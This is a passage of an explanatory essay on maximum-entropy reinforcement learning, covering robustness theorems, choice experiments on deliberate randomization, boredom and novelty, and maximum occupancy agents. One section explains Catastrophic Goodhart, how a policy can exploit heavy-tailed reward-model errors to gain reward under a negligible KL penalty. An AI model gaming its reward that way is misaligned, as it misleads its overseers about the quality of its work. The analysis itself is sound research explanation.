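| Remembers failures and tries the next most likely illness | 1.30 |

The square-root rule is best only if the physician learns nothing from failure. A physician who keeps notes needs about half as many attempts and never randomizes. The result therefore supports random choice for agents that can't remember, or that can't tell whether an attempt has failed.

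An agent with an entropy term follows the square-root rule at α = 1 if its reward for treatment i is ½ ln p(i). For tasks with many steps, the theorem requires a policy that produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the square root of the belief in it. Such a policy may not exist when chance affects the results. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but gives a way to find it only when success depends solely on the final state and action. In that case, the agent receives the half-logarithm reward at the last step and nothing before. On ten randomly generated bandit problems, agents trained this way converged to the lowest possible number of attempts.

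Eysenbach and Levine suggest that maximum-entropy methods may work well in general because they always solve some hidden-task problem, even if nobody knows which. This explains little, because any policy that gives every option a positive probability is optimal for some belief about the hidden task, namely the one proportional to π². The softmax dinner policy would be optimal if the household secretly wanted one particular dish, with probabilities of 87.9% for curry, 11.9% for soup and 0.2% for pasta, but nothing in the household's ratings suggests that it does.

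### Guarantees over a whole run

In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine prove separate theorems about changed rewards and changed dynamics, the rules that determine the next state. For rewards, they show that if the rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a positive probability, the maximum-entropy objective exactly equals the worst-case return over a set of changed rewards. The limit on the changes is an average over the states the policy visits, so an adversary choosing the changes can concentrate them in the states the agent visits most often.

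The theorem about dynamics is weaker. It requires positive rewards and an environment whose responses have finite entropy. For a run of T steps, it guarantees a worst-case return of at least T·exp(J), where J is the maximum-entropy objective in the original environment, calculated with a different, pessimistic reward:

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a).

The logarithm makes the agent more cautious because it magnifies differences among low rewards and shrinks those among high ones. The second term is the entropy of the environment's response, which favors places where results are already unpredictable and an adversary has less to exploit. Computing it usually requires a model of the environment, although a designer can leave it out if the randomness is the same everywhere.

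Using the pessimistic reward can change behavior considerably. In a one-step run with rewards of 8, 7 and 5 and the same environmental randomness after each action, the softmax of the logarithms makes each action's probability proportional to its reward, giving 40%, 35% and 25%. The expected reward is then 6.90, compared with 7.635 for the usual softmax. Because the guarantee is only a lower bound, the policy that maximizes it may not have the best worst case.

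For discrete actions, the adversary's budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes. But the set of changes this guarantee covers depends on the policy, so a higher score doesn't prove that a policy would cope better with a particular change, such as a heavier load. The set is also unusual. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine note that the adversary has to make the system noisier, because shifting the next state without adding noise would carry an infinite penalty. They acknowledge that their method may not be robust to the disturbances control engineers usually consider.

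A designer who has a list of possible rewards can look for a training reward whose protected set contains the whole list. Eysenbach and Levine tried this on ten bandit problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards. Their method achieved 91% of the best attainable worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly and 56% for optimizing the lowest listed reward for each action.

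### Tests with obstacles, moved targets and noise

The experiments in the 2021 paper mostly train an agent under one set of conditions and test it under another. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal. One agent had an entropy weight of 0.01, and a comparison agent used the same program with a weight of 0.00001. Eysenbach and Levine then placed three blocks, each 3 centimeters wide, across the usual path and tested each agent for 100 episodes. The comparison agent always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The agent with the higher weight took many different routes and often got around it.

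In a peg-insertion task, a program searched for the hole position that would make each agent fail. Eysenbach's blog post about the paper, also called *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gives the success rates.

| Distance the hole could move | Standard agent | Maximum-entropy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 cm | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Up to 2 cm | Almost never succeeded | 95% |

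Beyond 2 centimeters, neither agent could do the task. The protection is therefore real but narrow.

Adding noise to a standard agent doesn't reproduce the effect. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly later on, where it often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. A standard agent with Gaussian noise added to its actions could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized regions.

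The benefit depended on the entropy weight, α. Agents trained with every weight tested did well when the puck was left alone, but when the experimenters knocked it aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest weight withstood the bigger shifts. They concluded that robustness requires a relatively large weight. There is no general threshold, because α has to be judged against the scale of the rewards. It was 0.01 for the pushing robot and 10 for a button-pressing robot.

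A comparison with methods designed for robustness tested three simulated robots whose body mass was changed after training, using five training runs per method and 30 test episodes. With a large entropy weight, SAC was at least competitive with two methods that train against an explicit adversary. On Hopper, however, one of those two methods performed best under large changes in mass when it was given larger neural networks. Accordingly, the blog post recommends maximum-entropy learning for its simplicity, without claiming that it beats purpose-built methods.

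These experiments test maximum-entropy training in practice more than they test the theorems, since the paper's descriptions of the training setups don't mention the pessimistic reward that the dynamics theorem requires. A further test of changed rewards, on four control tasks, is almost circular because it scores each agent by the worst-case reward r(s, a) − ln π(a|s). The expected total of that reward is the maximum-entropy objective itself, so an agent trained to maximize that objective should score best.

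An entropy term can make an agent more robust in two ways. First, the agent can benefit from acting randomly during the test, as the pushing robot does. If the robot's designer made it deterministic beforehand, as in the removal test, it would return to a single route. Second, acting randomly during training gives an agent practice in recovering from its own odd moves, and that benefit can remain after the entropy term is removed.

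*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* supports the second explanation. The experimenters trained PPO controllers on two chaotic systems, with ten runs at each of five initial entropy weights, all of which fell to zero early in training. After training, they added noise to the controllers' observations, which had been noise-free until then. Controllers that started with a positive entropy weight lost less performance than those trained without entropy. For the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, robustness kept increasing with the initial weight. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it increased up to a point and then fell.

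The more robust controllers also tended to have smaller products of network weights, which limit how much a small error in the observation can change the action. This correlation across 50 controllers doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that a designer can sometimes get robustness from entropy early in training without keeping a varied policy.

### Reward errors that a KL penalty doesn't contain

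In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgments, and a language model then trains to maximize that reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The learned reward U is the true value V of an answer plus an error X. Designers hope the penalty will keep the language model close enough to the reference for the error not to matter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

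A rare kind of answer with an enormous error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a policy raises the probability of an error above t to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. This adds at least about 10 to the expected reward, since the policy gains t or more in a fraction 10/t of cases. The table gives the KL divergence when the reference's probability of such an error is 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

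| t | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain in measured reward stays the same. This also holds for larger gains, so a policy can reach any expected reward with a negligible penalty, even if its answers are no better on average than the reference model's. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

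The guarantee from the adversary game shows why raising α doesn't help when the error X is heavy-tailed. The true value falls short of the measured reward by Δ = X, so the guarantee subtracts α times the logarithm of the average of exp(X/α) under the reference policy. With a heavy-tailed error, this average is infinite at every α, so the guarantee gives no finite lower bound. The average is finite for a light-tailed error once α is large enough.

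Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering the penalty weight toward zero raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. The highest-scoring text they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These models therefore don't seem vulnerable to this failure, though future reward models might be.

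Heavy tails make the failure possible but not inevitable. The policies in the proof are one family among many that score well, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. A bounded reward, as in RLVR, rules out the failure entirely, but smaller mistakes are still possible. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, a KL penalty keeps the ratio of those answers to correct ones the same as under the reference policy.

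### If variety is only insurance

On this view, varied behavior is worth having only for the losses it prevents. If the meal-planning program knows the household's ratings and they won't change, the softmax at α = 1 gives up 0.365 points every evening without preventing any loss. The program should lower α as it becomes more certain, and propose only curry once no doubt remains. Even while doubt remains, varied behavior can lose more reward than it protects, as in tasks that need precise actions.

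Uncertainty alone doesn't justify mixing either. Suppose the household rates curry 8 and soup 2, or the reverse, with equal probability. Every policy has an expected rating of 5, so a program that maximizes expected reward gains nothing by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin does guarantee an average of 5 in either case, while proposing curry every night yields 8 or 2. A designer may therefore prefer the coin if they care about the worst case, or if they expect an opponent to choose the ratings after seeing the program's probabilities. The coin offers no protection if the opponent can choose the ratings after seeing which dish it selects.

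Feedback makes the insurance even less valuable. After one dinner, the program in this example can identify the dish the household prefers and earn 8 every evening from then on. The case for random behavior is strongest when a change could come without warning and the agent can't detect it or adapt in time. If a designer would want varied dinners even from a program that had the household's exact ratings, the designer must have a reason other than robustness.

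## Checking whether the term expresses a preference for mixing

A designer might keep the entropy term because randomizing seems good in itself. The term ranks a mixture above the options it contains, which no maximizer of expected utility would do. But people, animals and programs can produce the same mixture without liking it, so we can't tell why they mix from how often they choose each option.

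### A mixture that beats both of its parts

Suppose two dishes are each worth 1. Under the entropy objective, proposing the same one every night scores 1, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss each night scores 1 + α ln 2, or about 1.69 at α = 1. Economists call a set of outcomes with probabilities a *lottery*, and this objective ranks the mixed lottery above either sure one.

This ranking violates the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions from which decision theorists derive expected utility. According to the axiom, someone who likes A at least as much as B also likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". If A and B are the two equally good dishes, C is B again, and p is one half, the axiom implies that a coin toss between A and B is exactly as good as getting B for certain, whereas any positive α makes the coin toss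 better.

The objective can also prefer a lottery to a sure option that is better than every outcome of the lottery. At α = 1, a coin toss between two dishes that the household rates 7.5 each scores 7.5 + 0.693 = 8.193, while having curry for sure, rated 8, scores only 8. Many theories that give up the independence axiom still rule out such choices.

### Paying for improbability

Because entropy is average surprise, the program in effect receives r(a) − α ln π(a) each time it takes action a, so the same outcome scores higher when it was less likely. Suppose two households eat the same soup tonight and both rate it 7. One household's program always proposes soup, while the other's is the softmax program, which proposes it 25.9% of the time. At α = 1, the first dinner scores 7 and the second scores 8.349.

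This is hard to see as a value placed on what happens, because the difference comes entirely from dinners the program might have proposed but didn't. Treating "soup that had a 25.9% chance" and "soup that was certain" as different outcomes would remove the formal conflict with expected utility, but describing outcomes this finely would remove any other conflict just as easily.

The household may enjoy surprises, but surprise depends on the household's expectations, which may differ from the program's probabilities. A fixed menu that nobody has seen can surprise a household every evening, although its entropy is zero. A designer who wants surprise should measure it and include it in the reward.

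Probabilities can also matter because of fairness. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child, since the toss gives both a chance. The entropy term would reward this toss, but it would reward tossing a coin between two identical tickets for the same child just as much.

The usual entropy term also depends on who does the randomizing. If "let the waiter toss a coin" is a single action on the program's list, choosing it with certainty adds no entropy, whereas the program's own coin toss between the same two dishes adds ln 2 nats. The household has the same chance of getting each dish in both cases, so the term rewards a property of the policy, and two policies that produce the same lottery over dinners can receive different scores.

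### Theories of deliberate randomization

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested that they may do so on purpose. If someone prefers a mixture of two lotteries to either one alone, it makes sense for them to choose each lottery some of the time when asked repeatedly, in the proportions of their favorite mixture.

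*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a general theory. In its model, a person mixes options to get a better lottery over final prizes, much as an investor holds two assets to balance their risks. The person does not value randomness itself. For example, a person might score a lottery by multiplying two expected utilities, one based on a cautious view of money and the other on a daring view. Suppose lottery A scores 4 on the cautious view and 1 on the daring one, while B scores 1 and 4. Each has a product of 4, but an even mixture scores 2.5 on both views, for a product of 6.25.

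In this theory, options can complement each other. When a lottery C that scores 2.4 on both views is available alongside A and B, the person ignores C and chooses A half the time. Without B to complement A, the best mixture is only 10.7% A and 89.3% C. Removing B therefore makes the person choose A less often, which violates *regularity*, the rule that removing options never lowers the probability of choosing those that remain. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who fits their model and mixes for reasons other than indifference must violate regularity in at least one case.

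An entropy maximizer never does, since removing a dish from a softmax raises the share of every other dish. The entropy term belongs instead to a family of models in Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. The agent there maximizes

Σ [u(a)π(a) − c(π(a))],

where u is utility and c is a convex function that can reward spreading probability. Setting c(π) = απ ln π gives the entropy objective. All models in this family satisfy regularity, and as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, they give the agent an intrinsic incentive to randomize.

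Members of the family besides entropy can produce mixtures. If c(π) = π², the best dinner policy is 75% curry, 25% soup and no pasta. A designer who likes mixing among good dishes but never wants a clearly worse one might prefer this form.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that the same choices fit an agent guarding against an adversary, as in the robustness argument. They suggest that such an agent may want to avoid regret about the options it didn't choose. The same mathematics can therefore represent either a preference for mixing or a fear of bad surprises.

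### Experiments with repeated questions

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people vary their answers deliberately. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid each student for one randomly selected decision, so students could not diversify their winnings by varying their answers. In one part of the experiment, questions recurred far apart and without warning. In another, the same question appeared three times in a row, and the experimenters announced this in advance.

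| Behavior | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Varied their answers when repetitions were far apart | 90% |
| Varied their answers when repetitions came in a row | 71% |
| Paid for a coin flip to choose for them at least once | 29% |

The coin flip cost one token, worth five cents. In a questionnaire afterwards, most students who had varied their consecutive answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

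These results support a preference for mixing, but not the form an entropy term gives it. Almost all the variation occurred in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. One such question offered equal chances of 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens against equal chances of 16, 16, 94 or 94, and 39% of students varied their answers to it when repetitions were far apart. The average payoffs differ by 7.25 tokens, so if everyone used a softmax over average payoffs, α would have to be about 4.25 tokens to produce that 39%. Another question offered 17 tokens for certain against an even chance of 17 or 18. The averages differ by half a token, so the same softmax predicts that 75% of students would vary their answers, but only 6% did. This calculation assumes that students cared about average payoffs and shared one α, but Agranov and Ortoleva also found that differences in estimated expected utility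 explained little of the variation.

Higher stakes cause a similar difficulty. In a follow-up with payoffs ten times as large, half of the participants still varied their answers to a single question, about the same share as before. Under a softmax with a fixed α, that increase would turn odds of 5 to 1 into almost 10 million to 1. The odds would stay the same only if the two lotteries were worth exactly the same.

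In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let 144 students choose mixtures directly. In 79 tasks, the students used a slider to combine two lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30, while a pie chart showed the resulting chance of each prize. All but eight chose a mixture at least once, and only one student's choices fitted expected utility. Students who mixed more with the slider also tended to vary their answers more in repeated choices, though the comparison used only two questions. Because students could see the final chances, they may have chosen mixtures for those chances, as in the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, rather than for the randomness itself.

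Later work suggests that mixing is a fairly stable personal trait. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 participants make each decision twenty times at once, in two kinds of betting task and two kinds of game. Of these participants, 52% mixed in all four and 17% never mixed. In a separate online study, telling participants that the researchers wanted them not to mix made no difference. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most participants randomized in most questions, and they continued to do so as one option's value changed over a range too wide for ties to explain.

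Agranov and colleagues find that most theories based on preferences cannot explain their results. Models like that of Fudenberg and colleagues can, but Agranov and colleagues consider them a bit unsatisfactory because they explain mixing only by assuming a preference for it. An entropy term has the same limitation.

### The same softmax from other causes

A person who dislikes randomness can still choose with softmax probabilities. Suppose tastes change from night to night. Each dish is worth its usual rating r(a) plus a random amount ε(a), and the person always picks the dish that is best that night. If the random amounts are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, with

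P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/α)),

the choices follow the softmax exactly. To see why, define T(a) = exp(−[r(a) + ε(a)]/α), which is smallest for the best dish. T(a) behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of exp(r(a)/α). When several such events compete, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, and that is the softmax. Nothing in this person's preferences rewards variety, and an observer who could see tonight's tastes could predict tonight's dinner.

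Imperfect control gives the same result. Fudenberg and colleagues describe earlier models, including one by Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in which an agent must exert effort to avoid mistakes. If the disutility of that effort is α times the KL divergence from a uniform choice, the agent has the entropy objective, up to a constant. It would like to take the best action every time but accepts some errors because avoiding them takes effort.

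In the model of Matějka and McKay (2015), an agent doesn't know how good the options are, and attending to them reduces its reward in proportion to the information it gains, measured in nats. This penalty works like a KL penalty whose reference is the agent's own average behavior across situations. If all options look alike beforehand, the reference is uniform and the solution is the ordinary softmax. The agent's choices look random only to someone who knows the true values, because the agent acts on incomplete information.

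A softmax can describe a population's choices even when each person always chooses the same thing. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988) showed that the total demand of consumers who each pick one product according to a softmax model equals the demand of a single imaginary consumer with an entropy term in their utility. Suppose 70.5% of households want curry every night, 25.9% want soup and 3.5% want pasta. Their combined orders look like those of one household that enjoys mixing. A program that treated them as one and served everyone the mixture would give an average household its preferred dish on about 57% of evenings. Learning each household's preference would raise that to 100%.

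### Choices that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all produce the same choice frequencies, so a test has to include something besides the original choice. Suppose a person chooses among the three dishes with the softmax probabilities at α = 1. An experimenter offers two alternatives: a device that draws a dish with those same probabilities, or curry for certain. The table shows the average value of each arrangement if the random changes in taste average zero and the device removes any effort.

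| Reason for the softmax | Own choice | Device with the same odds | Curry for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a spread of outcomes | 8.349 | 8.349 | 8.000 |
| Tastes change | 8.349 | 7.635 | 8.000 |
| Precise choice takes effort | 7.250 | 7.635 | 8.000 |

Someone who likes the spread of outcomes doesn't mind whether they or the device draws the dish, but would give up 0.349 rating points by switching to curry. Someone with changing tastes wants to keep choosing, because the device's draw doesn't depend on what they feel like eating tonight. Letting the device choose would lose them 0.714, which is exactly α times the entropy. Someone who finds precise choice tiring would gladly accept curry for certain.

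The usual entropy term rewards only the agent's own randomness, so the device is worth 7.635 to the agent, just as it is to a person with changing tastes. Immediate repetition could separate the two if tastes stay the same for a few minutes, because a person with changing tastes would then give the same answer three times, while the entropy maximizer would make a new random draw each time. Agranov and Ortoleva use this idea in their announced repetitions, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out tastes that change between consecutive questions. The paid coin flips are stronger evidence against changing tastes, because someone who maximizes expected utility at the moment of choice has no reason to pay for a flip. The 71% who never paid for one may still have liked mixing, since they could randomize for free by varying their answers.

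A researcher can test whether an agent mixes because learning the options' values takes effort by telling it the values. An agent that mixes for this reason should stop once it knows them, whereas one that likes mixing should continue. Varied behavior can also come from a population of people who each choose consistently but differ from one another, and following individuals over time is enough to detect this.

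### Probability matching

*Probability matching*, a common pattern in psychology experiments, looks like a softmax but may have a different cause. Suppose a prize appears on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in 30%, independently each time. Always guessing left wins 70% of the time. Many people instead match these probabilities, guessing left on about 70% of trials, and win only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine cite reports of matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. In one comparison they describe, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better side.

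A group of animals can match, dividing between feeding places in proportion to the food supplied, even if no individual does. If two places supply food in a ratio of 7 to 3 and the ducks at each place share it equally, a 70/30 split of the flock means that every duck gets the same amount and none can gain by moving. Each duck may stay in one place and maximize its own food.

Eysenbach and Levine describe matching as equivalent to maximum-entropy learning, but this holds only if the reward is on the right scale. A softmax reproduces the chances p(a) of winning if and only if r(a) = α ln p(a), up to a constant. If the reward is the prize itself, matching and the softmax can still look similar. The table uses α = 0.472 so that they agree at 70%.

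| Chance that the better side wins | Matching | Softmax, prize of 1 | Softmax, prize of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 84.5% | 96.7% |

In an experiment with one prize and moderate odds, a researcher could easily mistake one rule for the other. Doubling the prize distinguishes them, because matching depends only on the chances of winning. Using three options can also distinguish them. If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, no single value of α produces matching across all three, because matching the first two requires α = 0.43, while matching the first and third requires 0.28.

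Agranov, Healy and Nielsen examined whether people match because they want to. In one question, participants chose twenty times between a bet that paid $25 with a probability of 75% and $5 otherwise, and a bet with those chances reversed. Always choosing the better bet has an expected payoff of $20, compared with $17.50 for matching, which here means choosing it fifteen times. More than 60% of participants mixed in at least one question of this kind. They mixed just as often when a single draw settled all twenty bets, so a mistaken belief that wins and losses even out over several draws can't explain the mixing.

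Another group made the twenty choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. This encouraged them to consider each bet separately, and the share who mixed fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%. The share stayed there when the same people returned to the original format, which suggests some had learned that mixing was a mistake. When the choice was between a risky bet and a sure $15, changing the format had no such effect. Mixing between two options that both have some appeal is therefore better evidence of a preference for mixing than sometimes choosing a bet that is worse than the alternative.

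## Comparing an entropy term with a human value for variety

Someone who wants a change from curry usually wants a dish they haven't eaten lately or have never tried. They care much less about whether the dish was chosen at random. An entropy term may still be a workable substitute for this preference, depending on what people want when they want variety.

### Novelty as an end in itself

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky names boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as one of three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He points out that people accept only some kinds of repetition. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and a scientist shouldn't get bored with changing beliefs to fit the evidence. But playing the same level of a video game forever would be dull, even if the pixels changed color slightly each time.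 Yudkowsky concludes that people want novelty at a middle level, between the basic processes that support everything else and the general methods and values that make them who they are. An activity is novel in this sense if a person can learn something from it that their earlier insights don't cover.

Yudkowsky argues that people want novelty for its own sake, even if boredom evolved because it made them explore. An efficient optimizer need not share this desire. His example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts much of its effort into searching for better methods. As the search yields less, it spends more of its time repeating the best method it has found.

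Suppose the meal-planning program has N dinners left and an endless supply of untried dishes, each with a fixed rating equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. To maximize the total rating, it should try new dishes until one rates above 10 − 10/(√N + 1), and then serve that dish every night. With 1,000 dinners left, the threshold is 9.69 and the program tries about 32 dishes on average, which takes up 3% of the dinners. With a million left, it tries about 1,000, or 0.1%. A longer future therefore justifies a longer search, but the search takes up a smaller share of it.

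Too much variety would also be a loss. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored faster than people do. Their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

### Boredom as a means to other ends

One commenter on the essay argues that boredom is a universal instrumental value, which nearly any agent needs whatever its goals. An efficient search avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, and this looks like boredom. On this view, the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space, which is a peculiarity of the example.

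The dinner program shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since it stops exploring while an endless supply of dishes remains untried. It stops because another search would lose more than it is likely to gain. The commenter's argument is stronger if conditions keep changing. For example, if ratings drift or the kitchen keeps getting new equipment, old discoveries lose their value and there is always a reason to explore. But the program would explore at the rate that maximizes ratings, which may be much lower than the household would like.

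The economist Robin Hanson doubts that most people want the kind of novelty Yudkowsky describes. He says many are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a promotion, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it. Yudkowsky asks in reply whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the theater. He thinks their lives look repetitive only because Hanson describes them in such general terms.

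Other commenters had a similar exchange about games. Some players enjoy playing the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others need each new installment of the adventure series *Final Fantasy*. People may differ in how much novelty they want. Alternatively, the first group may notice finer differences between races, or playing against friends may make every race new. The two sides disagree more about which activities count as the same than about what people do. If Hanson is right about even some people, a designer can't assume that every household wants the same amount of variety, or wants it for the same reason.

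The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps people decide when to stop exploiting a known benefit and look for something better. In three experiments that varied how much information the task environment offered, participants reported more boredom when there was little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more. This fits the commenter's account of what boredom is for. But the researchers also suggest that information-seeking may have acquired a value of its own, independent of immediate reward, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. Experiments of this kind don't settle the dispute, because a drive that evolved as a means can feel like an end in itself to the person who has it.

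### What an entropy term leaves out

An entropy term keeps rewarding variety after the agent has learned the task. In this respect, it resembles the value Yudkowsky describes more than the paperclip maximizer's search does, but it rewards a different kind of variety.

The softmax program chooses each dinner without using any record of earlier ones, so at α = 1 it repeats the previous night's dish on 57% of evenings. Even a uniform choice among the three dishes would do so on a third of evenings. The entropy term also gives curry the same credit, 0.349 points, the first time it is served and the thousandth.

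A designer can fix this by storing recent dinners in the state and subtracting a penalty for repeats, whether or not the household rates repeated dishes lower. Suppose the program loses m points when it serves the same dish two nights running. If curry is rated 8 and soup 7, serving curry every night scores 8 − m per night and alternating the two averages 7.5, so a reward maximizer alternates whenever m is above 0.5. This policy has no entropy, but it never repeats the previous night's dinner or serves pasta. Its average rating of 7.5 is slightly below the softmax's 7.635.

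Alternating two dishes for fifty years would also be boring. With a penalty based on the total number of past servings, every dish on a finite menu would eventually stop being new. One commenter observes that interest can recover, so strawberries every six months need not keep getting less enjoyable. A penalty that fades with time would allow for this recovery. Any of these penalties could be combined with an entropy term, which would then mainly make the order of the dishes less predictable.

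Raw entropy counts outcomes as different even when nobody would notice the difference. Suppose an agent randomly picks one of 100 games and one of two nearly identical shades for each of 1,000 pixels. The choice of game contributes ln 100 = 4.6 nats and the shades contribute 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 nats, so 99% of the entropy comes from the shades. A designer can apply the entropy term only to the choice of game, as with other duplicate options. But a designer can also group outcomes too broadly. A chess program runs the same algorithm in every game, so all its games would count as the same under a sufficiently general description.

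An entropy term can give little reward for staying with one activity long enough to get good at it. Suppose an agent plays one of ten equally good games each evening. The entropy of its choice is highest, at 2.303 nats, if it picks a game uniformly at random each time. If it stays with each game for 100 evenings on average before switching to one of the other nine at random, the entropy is only 0.078 nats per evening. It would get much better at each game this way, but its entropy bonus would be about 3% as large. The designer could have the agent choose a game once every few months and reward only the entropy of that choice.

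An entropy term gives a program 0.693 nats every evening for tossing a fair coin between two familiar dishes, though the program learns nothing new. *Information gain* measures learning more directly, as the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the program starts with a 50% probability that the household likes a new dish, and each tasting gives the right answer 80% of the time. The first tasting has an information gain of 0.193 nats and the second 0.126. However many tastings follow, the expected total can't exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

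A reward for information gain would replace the reward for entropy in the agent's choices. If the state includes the agent's beliefs, information gain is an ordinary reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Adding an entropy term would only make the agent sometimes choose actions from which it learns less.

Information gain still isn't quite what Yudkowsky has in mind. Reading a random 1,000-digit number provides an information gain of 2,303 nats but no insight into anything else. A closer measure would be how much an experience improves the agent's predictions about other things, but this is harder to compute. A program rewarded for learning will also return to its favorite dish once it has nothing left to learn about the menu.

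| What a person may want | What an entropy term does | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| No recent repeats | Gives repeats the same credit | Add recent choices to the state and penalize repeats |
| Differences that matter | Counts every listed option | Apply the term to classes of option |
| Time to develop skill | Rewards frequent switching | Apply the term to longer activities |
| New insights | Ignores what the agent knows | Replace the term with a reward for learning |

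### Agents with no goal except entropy

The agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study have no external reward. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent's goal is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future paths of actions and states. Food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

To turn this idea into a formula, they look for a function C(p) that gives the gain from making a transition that had probability p. They impose four conditions:

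1. The gain depends only on the probability of the transition.
2. It is larger for less probable transitions.
3. It changes smoothly with p.
4. Gains add up along a path, so the expected gain from two steps equals the expected gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second.

The only function that meets these conditions is C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive. Applying the fourth condition to a path with probability 1 gives C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so a transition with probability 1 gains nothing. A step of probability t followed by a uniform choice among n results gives C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Differentiating with respect to t and using smoothness shows that t times the slope of C is the same for every t, and only a logarithm has this property. The expected gain is therefore proportional to entropy.

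If someone accepts the theorem's conditions, entropy is the only measure they can use. But the first condition, that the gain depends only on a probability, excludes most of what Yudkowsky cares about. Under that condition, the gain can't depend on whether the agent has made the same move before, whether the result resembles other results, or whether the agent learns from it.

At each step, the agent receives

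−α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s, a),

where α weights the entropy of its own choices and β the entropy of the environment's responses. The best attainable value of a state is

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp[(βH(s′|s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/α],

where H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state after action a. This is the soft Bellman equation with βH in place of the external reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that it has a unique solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. At β = 0 the temperature has no effect on the policy, because there is no reward to weigh entropy against.

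The agent avoids death because the model gives a dead agent only one action, staying put, with one result, forever, so its future entropy is zero. If α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and a living agent always has nine actions, the value of being alive is ln 9/(1 − 0.9) = 22.0 nats. When the agent must choose between one action that keeps it alive and one that kills it, the odds in favor of staying alive are 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to 1. The same incentive kept the walking robot doing the splits, but here the designers intend it.

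A KL penalty with a uniform reference can't replace the entropy here. As at the earlier fork, it doesn't reward having more actions, so the best policy is a random walk regardless of danger.

### What the simulated agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared these agents with reward maximizers, which earned rewards for eating in the first test below and for staying alive in the others. They usually made the reward maximizer ε-greedy and set ε so that both agents lived about equally long. Differences in behavior therefore don't arise simply because only one agent acts at random.

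| Setting | Maximum-occupancy agent | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food in each | Visited all four rooms | Stayed near one food source most of the time |
| Mouse, cat and one food source | Lured the cat around an obstacle in both directions about equally often | Made up to 90% of its laps clockwise |
| Cart balancing a pole | Swung the pole from side to side without dropping it | Kept the pole nearly upright |
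| Four-legged robot | Walked, jumped and spun, and traveled far | Made short trips and often stayed in place |

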